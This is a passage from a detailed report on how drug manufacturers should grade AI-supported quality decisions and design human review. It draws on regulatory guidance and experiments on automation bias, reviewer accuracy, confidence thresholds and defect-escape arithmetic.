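| Training drafts | A slide contains a wrong detail | Yes | Yes; staff work from the approved SOP | Not critical |

Classifying deviations is the hardest decision to mark as critical or not. Someone reviews the batch record before release and could notice a misclassified deviation. But that reviewer will probably look hardest at the deviations marked major or critical, so the check depends partly on the class the AI proposed.

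Testing a sample of the product is independent of the AI output, but it may still miss the error. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, describes an AI camera that checks the fill level of every vial. The plant also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before release. The FDA rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high and the model's influence on it as low, so it rates the overall risk as medium. Under the three questions, the decision would stay critical. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has only about a 2% chance of including one. The sample test would be much more likely to detect the problem if a machine underfilled the whole batch.

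The first question assumes that the reviewer misses the error. Under the FDA's device guidance, a human check can lower the risk rating of software. In one example, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, and high if the software does the checking too. This makes sense for deciding how thoroughly to test the software, but it would be circular in a register. Deviation classifications would be marked non-critical because a person approves them, and the plant could then remove that person because the classifications were non-critical. It is safer to grade the decision as if nobody had reviewed the output, and to record the human review in a separate column.

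The rule also leaves out the probability that the AI is wrong, which is a more debatable choice given how Q9 defines risk. It does so because a plant often does not know this probability when it first lists a tool, and because a low error rate can be misleading when volume is high. If the plate reader wrongly cleared one plate in 1,000, the example plant would still miss about two contaminated plates a month. But the rule marks many decisions as critical, and having people review all of them might overload the reviewers. The plant should therefore consider probability when it decides how much testing and review each critical decision needs.

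### Who grades, and how carefully

Two sensible people can grade the same decision differently. FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023) lists high levels of subjectivity in risk assessments as one of four problems that led to the revision of Q9. The others were product shortages caused by manufacturing problems, confusion about how formal an assessment should be, and a lack of clarity about risk-based decisions. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, ICH's business plan suggested that better control of subjectivity could help reduce defects and recalls, but the plan was written before anyone could have measured this effect.

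Q9(R1) attributes subjectivity to differences in how people perceive hazards, vague risk questions and badly designed scoring scales. It says firms can reduce subjectivity but not eliminate it. "What happens if the model closes a complaint that reports an infection?" is easier to answer consistently than "How risky is AI in complaints?" Scales need written definitions that explain, for example, how a severity score of 6 differs from a 7. A plant can also have two people grade each decision separately and then discuss the differences.

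Incentives are probably a bigger problem than perception. A tool's owner has less work if its decisions are graded as not critical, and the plant's figures may look better too. If the example plant regraded its plate readings as not critical, the share of critical decisions in which a person acts first would rise from about one in seven to more than half, even though nobody would have reviewed any more plates. The quality unit should therefore approve every grade, and any downgrade should require new evidence.

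Under Q9(R1), how formal an assessment should be depends on how uncertain, important and complex the matter is. A line in the register is enough for the training drafts. The plate reader probably needs a microbiologist, an engineer and someone who understands the model to assess the risks together and write a separate report. A shortage of staff or money does not justify a less formal assessment. For familiar cases, the plant can avoid a new assessment by writing a standing rule into an SOP, for example that any tool that closes complaints is critical.

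A low grade does not exempt a decision from legal requirements either. Q9(R1) rules out using risk management to justify a practice that regulations would otherwise forbid. A US drug maker that graded its batch record summaries as not critical would still need its quality unit to review the records.

Grades also go out of date. The Government of Canada treats a system as new if officials use it for a different group of clients. The equivalent for a plant is using a model at another site, which was the mistake with Bhandari's deviation classifier. Canada exempts retraining that does not significantly change what a model can do. Drug makers should be stricter, since PIC/S's draft calls for an evaluation of any change to a model, including whether the model needs a new test.

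### When AI only drafts the report

Many in the industry would call it non-critical for AI to turn an operator's rough notes into the description in a deviation report, as long as it doesn't classify or close the deviation. Busse, Mettler and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Manufacturing and Supply*, report on a September 2025 workshop in Basel where more than 130 people from drug companies, technology firms and regulators discussed such uses. They describe a clear consensus that generative AI can support non-critical steps, and their main example is drafting the first description of a deviation before it enters the quality system. This is useful evidence of industry opinion, but it does not commit any regulator. A generative AI tool condensed the round-table answers into the summaries that the panels discussed, and it may have left out some disagreement.

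In both US and Canadian government guidance, whether AI-written text is covered depends on how people use it. The FDA's draft guidance excludes drafting and other work aimed at efficiency, provided that it does not affect patient safety or drug quality. The Government of Canada excludes drafting that does not affect anyone's rights, but includes summaries that officers use to decide whether someone is eligible.

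A deviation report is next used to classify the deviation. Suppose an operator notes that the pressure in the filling room fell below its limit for four minutes while vials were open, and the AI writes that "a brief pressure fluctuation occurred during operations". The AI's sentence is fluent and arguably true, but it omits the facts that would make the fault major, and a reviewer who saw only the draft could easily approve a classification of minor.

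The workshop participants relied on a person who verifies every draft. That is a sensible safeguard, but under the grading rule a review of the output itself cannot lower the grade. The grade should depend on whether the fault is classified from the original evidence. If the person who classifies it receives the operator's notes and the pressure log and works from them, a bad draft will very probably be noticed before it does harm, and the plant can reasonably call the drafting non-critical. The drafting is critical if the draft replaces the notes, or if the notes are attached but the classifier, whether a person or a second model, works only from the draft.

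## How often people catch AI errors, and what changes that

A person who reviews AI outputs can accept an incorrect output or reject a correct one. Automation bias makes people accept incorrect outputs, and most rules on oversight aim to prevent that. Rejecting a correct output can also let a defect through, for example when the AI flags a defective part and the reviewer clears it. Researchers have measured both mistakes, though mostly with online workers, students, doctors or teachers. Only one of these experiments tested factory staff on the products they normally inspect.

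### Circuit boards at Siemens

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran that experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021, so the AI was an image model of that time. They published the results in December 2024 in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*.

The 48 workers had an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of which showed a missing, wrong or faulty component. They had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per image, but typically took about 5 seconds. For each image, every worker saw the same quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers told them that the AI could make mistakes but not how often. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the areas the AI had flagged as abnormal.

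Workers with only the score caught 82.0% of the defects, and workers with the heatmap caught 93.0%. The AI alone caught 92.9%, so workers with only the score did worse than the system they were checking.

An obvious explanation would be that they trusted the AI too much, but the numbers point the other way. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 5 errors in 200 images: it passed 2 defective boards and flagged 3 good ones. The same percentages give the average worker's mistakes:

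| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective boards missed, of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Wrong AI outputs accepted, of 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | – |
| Right AI outputs overruled, of 195 | 12.7 | 2.7 | – |

Workers who saw only the score missed 5 defects on average. At most 0.7 of those misses can have come from accepting a wrong output. In the other 4 or so, the AI had flagged the board and the worker cleared it.

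A likely reason is that a low score suggests a defect without showing where it is. The worker scans a crowded board for a few seconds, finds nothing and approves it. With a heatmap, the worker can look straight at the suspicious spot. Workers with heatmaps decided about as quickly as those without.

The heatmap group missed about as many defects as the AI alone, but mostly different ones. They caught nearly every defect that the AI had passed, and cleared about 2 that it had flagged. This suggests rejecting every board that either the AI or the worker rejects. If the plant had used this rule and the workers had made the same judgments, even the score-only group would have let through fewer than 1 defect in 28, but would have rejected up to about 11 good boards. Senoner and colleagues did not test this rule, and workers might behave differently under it.

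The results also show that frequent overrides can be a misleading sign of careful review. The score-only workers overruled about 17 outputs each, compared with about 8 for the heatmap workers, but missed more defects.

This is the best evidence on real inspectors, but it comes from one factory, and the figures for overruling wrong outputs (86.4% with the score, 96.9% with the heatmap) are based on the same 5 boards. Defects were also much more common than on a normal line, at 14% of images. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably mattered little because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the detection rates may not apply to a normal line. An inspector who sees one defect a day may well miss more than 7% of them. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the AI helped the inspectors.

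### When an explanation helps

The same researchers repeated the test in 2024 with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion, and the AI found five of them. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without a heatmap. But the heatmap reduced false alarms, which raised balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on healthy and diseased images) from 79.1% to 83.8%.

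But the heatmap did not help the radiologists overrule the AI when it was wrong. They overruled 57.7% of its wrong outputs with the score alone and 50.8% with the heatmap. They followed 72.4% of its right outputs with the score alone and 82.1% with the heatmap. The heatmap seems to have made them agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, although the figures for wrong outputs again rest on only about 5 images.

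The difference between the two settings probably comes from what people can confirm by looking. Anyone can see that a component is missing once someone points to where it should be, but a faint shadow on a lung stays ambiguous even when circled. If so, heatmaps should help inspectors more with cracks and missing parts than with haze or slight discolouration.

Written explanations have worked less well. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong AI recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation.

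A newer experiment supports the same conclusion, but the account of it is second-hand. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge. Some saw a language model's pass-or-reject recommendation, some saw the recommendation with a written rationale, and some worked without AI. The recommendation alone brought decisions closer to those of a four-expert panel. Adding the rationale removed that gain, because evaluators became less willing to override wrong recommendations, especially wrong rejections. Okoone gives rates of agreement with the AI (roughly 75% with or without the rationale) but no error counts, so the article is better evidence for the direction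 of the effect than for its size. The benchmark was also expert opinion, which is less reliable than a physical defect such as a missing component.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some explanations may still help while others hurt. A heatmap directs reviewers to something they can check, whereas a fluent paragraph can seem like a reason not to check. For a deviation report, the closest equivalent to a heatmap would be a link to the lines in the pressure log that support the proposed class. That seems worth trying, but none of these experiments tested it.

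### Which errors people miss

Much of the review work in a drug plant involves comparing text and numbers with a source. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar task with 2,784 online workers in the US. Participants saw tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.

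How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

- They caught 82% of misspelt numbers, such as those with two digits swapped.
- They caught about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category.
- They caught 31% of errors that they could find only by applying the definitions printed on the screen.

On one table, the AI's figure was right but recognising this took specialist knowledge. Only 21% of participants accepted it.

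A reviewer of deviation reports does both easy and hard versions of this task. Spotting two swapped digits in a lot number is similar to the easy version. Deciding whether a pressure fault is minor or major requires applying written criteria to the facts, which is where the participants did worst. Trained quality staff should do better than online workers given a short tutorial, but the experiment does not show by how much.

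Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so time spent was a poor clue to whether they had noticed an error. Scepticism about AI was a better predictor. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more right figures. This finding is a correlation, and the researchers had measured attitudes for only a minority of participants, so it does not show that hiring sceptics or making reviewers more sceptical would help.

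Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment cannot separate errors that the suggestions caused from errors that people would have made anyway. Vicente and Matute included such a group in the last of their three experiments, in which 243 online participants classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The AI gave wrong advice on all 10 samples of one type, out of 60 in total. People working alone misclassified 4% of those 10 samples. People who saw the AI's advice, with no warning that it might be wrong, misclassified 35%, most of which they would have got right on their own.

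The AI did help on another difficult type of sample, where its advice was right. People made errors on 13% of these samples when working alone and on 3% to 5% with the AI's advice. Over all 60 samples, people with AI made about 4 errors, which was fewer than the AI's 10 but more than the roughly 2 that people made alone.

After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned participants still misclassified 24% of the affected type of sample, compared with 6% among people who had never had AI advice. A plant that relies on staff to take over when a model fails should therefore not assume that they will judge as they did before they started using it.

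Experience does not seem to prevent automation bias either. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience.

### The pull of a proposed answer

Some of this effect may come from having any suggestion, whoever made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list marking its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposal was too harsh for some of the teachers, whose exercise deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, whose exercise deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had.

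When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

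A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points out. Even when the proposed mark came from a colleague and the teachers had the correct answers in front of them, they corrected only about half of that error. The AI label made this somewhat worse, but most of the problem was there without it. A plant that fills in "minor" before the reviewer opens the report risks biasing the reviewer in the same way, whether software or a colleague entered it.

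The AI label had a larger estimated effect on teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the groups' estimates overlap. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the most technically confident person in the quality unit will be the best reviewer.

### Why people reject right outputs

Like the Siemens workers who cleared correctly flagged boards, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found something similar in online fact-checking and attributed it largely to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. The fact-checkers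 also made less effort when the AI was confident. A person can therefore give AI too little weight in general and still fail to check it when it is confident but wrong.

People may also reject correct AI outputs because of how accepting them looks to others. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would help decide who got a better-paid second job. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

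Workers switched answers in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see them switch and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when switching was visible. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at choosing when to switch. They switched less often even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. Telling them that the evaluator already knew of their good track record did not help either.

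Their concern was reasonable. Almog later asked workers to rate one another, with pay that depended only on the other person's accuracy. The workers still marked each other down slightly more for three additional switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

This matters for plants because PIC/S's draft Annex 22 would have firms monitor the people who review AI outputs. If reviewers suspect that frequent agreement will look lazy, they may overrule the AI just to look diligent. In Almog's experiment, workers did better when the evaluator saw only their accuracy, so plants would probably do well to judge reviewers on accuracy. However, the workers were freelancers competing for a contract, and they may care more about appearances than permanent staff do. The AI in this task was also worth following, and with a worse one, the same reluctance to follow it could have raised accuracy.

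### Warnings, effort and pay

The cheapest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tried this in all three of their experiments and looked at the samples on which the AI was always wrong:

- Among 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these samples. The figure was 20% for those who read that 80% were correct, and 29% for those who read neither.
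- Among 198 online participants, a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors went with an error rate of about 17%, against about 30% without it.
- Among the 243 participants in the last experiment, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on: 32% with the warning and 35% without.

In the first experiment, only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. A warning is easy to give and may help, but a plant should not count it as a safeguard. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the teacher study, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see specifically how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing training to do this. A plant could at least give a more specific warning than "AI can make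 errors". In Bhandari's case, "this model was not trained on reports from a packaging site" would have helped the reviewers much more.

Requiring people to correct the errors they find can make them catch fewer. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but their overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a critical decision, however, a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm. Many quality systems similarly require a written justification to override an output but only one click to approve it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge whether the output is right and another correct it.

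Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain with a simple model why effort has this effect. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the probability that the AI is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> the probability that the reviewer would be right working alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that a rational reviewer accepts the AI's answer when

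*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort subtracts 0.2. The last term is then 0.1, so a reviewer who would be right 95% of the time alone does best to accept answers from an AI that is right 85% of the time. A plant makes this worse if it rewards speed, which increases the amount subtracted for effort, or if it rarely discovers wrong approvals, which lowers the expected penalty.

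In the model, a bonus for correct independent work can cancel the effect of effort. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned a fixed amount per correct answer. A second earned less per answer plus a bonus for each image they correctly identified themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI was not confident.

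| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly changed what people did, but when every image carried a bonus, some participants said they chose to "solve" an image only to collect the money, then gave the AI's answer. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The paper reports them as statistically significant, but they are between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations, and differences that small between groups of 60 would normally be hard to tell from chance. A bonus tied to low confidence also does nothing about confident errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate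 10% of participants had no meaningful effect.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing a proposed answer sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them record their own judgement first, which also documents what they would have decided alone. But none of these experiments compared judging first with judging second, including Almog's, in which all the freelancers answered first. Senoner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which designs that forced people to think analytically about AI advice reduced overreliance, and asking for a judgement first is one way to do that. However, the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so the plant loses most of the time it hoped to save. That may be acceptable for 120 deviations a month, but probably not for thousands of microbial plates.

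The evidence for the remedies is therefore uneven, and most of it does not come from inspectors:

| Remedy | Who took part | Result | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show where the suspected fault is | 48 factory workers; 113 radiologists | Workers caught more defects; radiologists had fewer false alarms but found no more lesions | Good for visible defects, but from one factory |
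| Add a written rationale | 220 clinicians; 228 evaluators | Made wrong advice more persuasive | Moderate; no inspectors |
| Warn that the AI makes errors | 616 students and online participants | Helped in two experiments, but hardly at all in the third while the AI was on | Mixed; no inspectors |
| Make flagging an error as easy as approving | 2,784 online workers | People flagged more errors but also rejected more right figures | Good for the change in behaviour; no gain in overall accuracy; no inspectors |
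| Pay a bonus | 2,784 and 180 online workers | General bonuses did not help; a targeted one may have | Weak; no inspectors |
| Hide from evaluators how often reviewers agree with the AI | 450 freelancers | Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points higher | Good for that task; no inspectors |
| Judge before seeing the AI's answer | – | Not compared with judging afterwards | Plausible, but no direct test here |

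### Assumptions that fail

EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that can be wrong. Its evidence is mostly cases from public services, medicine and transport, but quality procedures rely on several of the same assumptions.

Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone depends on the task and on what the reviewer sees. At Siemens, workers shown only a score missed more defects than the AI did, while most of those shown a heatmap outperformed it. In the tissue experiment, people with AI did worse than people without it.

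Procedures also tend to rely on the AI to pass difficult cases to a person. EDPS points out that many systems cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may have no way to hand the case over.

It is more dangerous to assume that review can make up for a weak model. EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. Draft Annex 22 allows less testing of a model whose outputs a person reviews, which rests on a similar assumption. In the tissue experiment, the AI was wrong one time in six, and its users let about a third of those errors through on a task they could do almost perfectly alone. Reduced testing seems defensible only if the plant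 has shown that its reviewers catch the kinds of error the model makes, for instance by placing known errors among their cases.

The EDPS also questions whether reviewers can use their formal authority in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

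Finally, reviewers may put other goals ahead of catching errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments, many staff processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI than a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A quality reviewer who believes management wants the batch shipped may accept the AI's "minor" rating for the same reason, and a better heatmap would not change that.

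## Choosing what the person does in each decision

Once a plant has marked its critical decisions, it has to choose the person's role in each one. Cheng and Cheng divide that role into four choices: when the system calls on a person, who that person is, what they do, and through which channel the request reaches them. The errors a person can catch depend largely on when they look and what they are allowed to do.

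### Six roles

The person can judge first and see the AI's answer afterwards. For example, a reviewer reads the report of a pressure fault, records "major", then sees that the AI proposed "minor", and keeps or changes the class. The AI cannot sway the first judgement, but it saves no time. If classifying a deviation takes 20 minutes, the example plant's 120 deviations take 40 hours a month. When the reviewer and the AI disagree and one of them is right, the reviewer can correct the error by choosing the right class, but comparing answers cannot reveal a serious fault that both consider minor.

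Approving an AI proposal is usually quicker, because the reviewer starts with an answer and, in a good design, the evidence for it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task much like reading a batch record. The software checked debt-collection cases, about 55 pages each, against seven legal requirements and quoted the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students reviewed cases with or without it. Students with the software were right about each requirement 5.3 percentage points more often and took about 26% less time. It saved the most time where a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages for a date or an amount.

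The students caught most of the software's mistakes but accepted some that students without the software had avoided. A reviewer who approves proposals can catch an error that the evidence on the screen contradicts, but will probably miss one that depends on a page the software never retrieved.

Software can also screen proposals before anyone sees them. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes corrections to the machining of titanium rotor blades. One component checks each proposal for physical plausibility, safety limits and missing sources. It sends weak proposals back or escalates them to an engineer, who also approves the ones that pass. This spares the engineer the obvious mistakes, though any remaining mistakes may be harder to spot among so many good proposals. The system has corrected blades only in simulation,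 and Hoang and colleagues did not test how well engineers review its proposals.

In exception review, the person sees only the cases that the AI flags or scores with low confidence, so their workload depends on how many of these there are. They can correct false alarms and settle doubtful cases, but cannot catch errors in cases the AI passes with confidence.

AI can also act as a second reader. A person decides without it, then the AI checks the same case and reopens it if their answers differ. A different person should settle the disagreement, since the first may defend their own answer. People still have to judge every case in full and also review the reopened ones, but the AI can catch a tired inspector's slip, and an inaccurate AI mostly wastes time. Defects that both readers miss still get through.

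Auditing a sample takes much less work, but it protects few individual cases. Suppose the example plant's AI wrongly clears 2 of its 1,900 plates in a month and a microbiologist rereads 100 of them. The sample has about a 10% chance of including a wrongly cleared plate. If a camera fault raised the error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to about 95%. An audit is therefore much better at detecting a model that has gone wrong than at catching a rare error. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends auditing the person and the AI as a pair, for instance by having a second expert examine some of the cases. That would also reveal a reviewer who habitually confirms whatever the AI proposes.

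Finally, the plant can have no routine review but give someone the right to stop the process. This takes almost no work until someone uses it. An operator may notice that a camera has stopped rejecting anything, but not that it has passed one cracked vial. The operator will also notice problems late. If the camera checks 300 vials a minute and the operator takes ten minutes to notice a dirty lens, 3,000 vials will have gone through, so the plant must be able to find and recheck them.

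### How a defect escapes

An escape is a real defect or serious event that passes every check. When a person reviews what an AI has already judged, a defect can escape in two ways. The AI can miss it and the person can miss it too, or the AI can flag it and the person can clear it. No single defect can escape both ways, so the two probabilities add up:

P(escape) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed) + P(AI flags) × P(person clears, given that the AI flagged)

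All these probabilities refer to items that really are defective. The person's miss rate in the first term is probably higher than usual, because defects that are hard for the AI to detect are often hard for people too.

Under exception review, nobody looks at what the AI passes, so the probability that the person misses whatever the AI misses is 1. The first term then equals the AI's miss rate.

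Suppose 1,000 defective parts reach an AI that misses 10% of them. A person who looks at those misses 40% of them, and clears 5% of the parts that the AI rightly flagged. These rates are invented:

| Arrangement | Missed by the AI and not caught | Flagged by the AI and cleared | Total escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone; every flag is a rejection | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI alone, with a person auditing 5% of what it passes before shipment | 97 | 0 | 97 |
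| Person sees only flagged parts | 100 | 45 | 145 |
| Person checks every output and has the last word | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Person checks every output; either can reject | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Exception review has the most escapes. At a given AI setting, it can't have fewer escapes than the AI alone, because the person can only clear flags. It is useful because the person also clears false alarms, so the plant can set the AI to flag more parts. If the AI then missed only 2% of defects and the person still cleared 5% of the correct flags, 20 + 49 = 69 defective parts would escape. A plant that adds exception review without changing the setting wastes fewer parts but has more escapes.

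The last row has the fewest escapes because nobody can clear a flag. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this rule "diagnostic alertness". The rule also wastes the most good parts, because it adds the person's false alarms to the AI's. A compromise is to let one person reject a part but require two to clear a flag. That would have suited the Siemens inspectors who saw only a score, because the AI had flagged most of the defects they missed.

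### Setting the threshold for complaints

The example plant's complaint software closes a complaint if its confidence that there is no quality problem is above a threshold. A reviewer spends 6 minutes on each of the 300 complaints the software leaves open each month. Suppose that 1% of the closed complaints are real quality problems at a threshold of 0.90, and 0.3% are at 0.97.

| Threshold | Closed by AI | Real problems among them | Read by a person | Reviewer hours | Extra hours |
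| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 210 | 2.1 | 90 | 9 | – |
| 0.97 | 120 | 0.36 | 180 | 18 | 9 |
| No automatic closing | 0 | 0 | 300 | 30 | 21 |

Raising the threshold to 0.97 sends about 1.7 more real problems a month to a person and takes roughly 5 hours of work for each one. Ending automatic closing sends the remaining 0.36 a month to a person and takes another 12 hours a month, or about 33 hours per real problem.

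A reviewer will not recognise every problem. If they miss one in five, the number of undetected problems among these 210 complaints falls from 2.1 a month to about 0.7 at the higher threshold, and to about 0.4 with no automatic closing. Raising the threshold looks clearly worthwhile. Ending automatic closing justifies twelve hours a month if one of the remaining problems could be an infected patient, but not if they are all crooked labels.

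The plant doesn't have to rely on the score alone. Cheng and Cheng list other reasons to call on a person, including a large possible impact and a case unlike those in the system's data. Whatever the score, the plant could send a reviewer every complaint that mentions an injury or infection and every complaint about a product launched last month.

The 0.3% is the hardest number to obtain. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, someone would have to check about 1,000 closed complaints and find no real problem among them. At 120 a month, that takes more than eight months. The plant could get the data sooner by running the software on old complaints with known outcomes, provided the model was not trained on them. Until it has that data, the plant should let the software score complaints but not close them.

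Any threshold also works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in AUC. People working with the higher-AUC AIs were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided judgement. A plant choosing between two models with the same accuracy should therefore prefer the one with the higher AUC.

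In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI's confidence scores were good enough to help decide which cases people should take over. They ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People took over the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy over all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people were shown the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict. A plant with one reviewer per case would probably gain less, since majority votes were clearly more accurate than individuals.

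The approach failed on harder material. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a small 2025 language model on 1,586 questions of many kinds. On questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that confidence was also close to useless in a quiz game when the human and AI players disagreed, which is when a reviewer most needs it. A plant should measure the AUC on its own cases before choosing a threshold.

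### Whether a person makes a good AI worse

The escape formula shows that a reviewer who reduces escapes with one AI can increase them with a better one. In the example with 1,000 defective parts, a reviewer with the last word rescued 60 that the AI had missed and cleared 45 that it had caught, for a net gain of 15. Suppose a better AI misses only 40. The same reviewer, performing as before, rescues 24 and clears 48, so 64 defects escape instead of the 40 that would have escaped without the review.

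*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

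One set of experiments in their data illustrates both results. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

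That review is now partly out of date, since most of the AI in it was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the review's experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is a correlation across very different studies. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

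Campagner and colleagues worked out when a pair will be more accurate than both of its members. Assume that the final answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree. Then only disagreements matter, and two conditions are both necessary and sufficient:

- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not.
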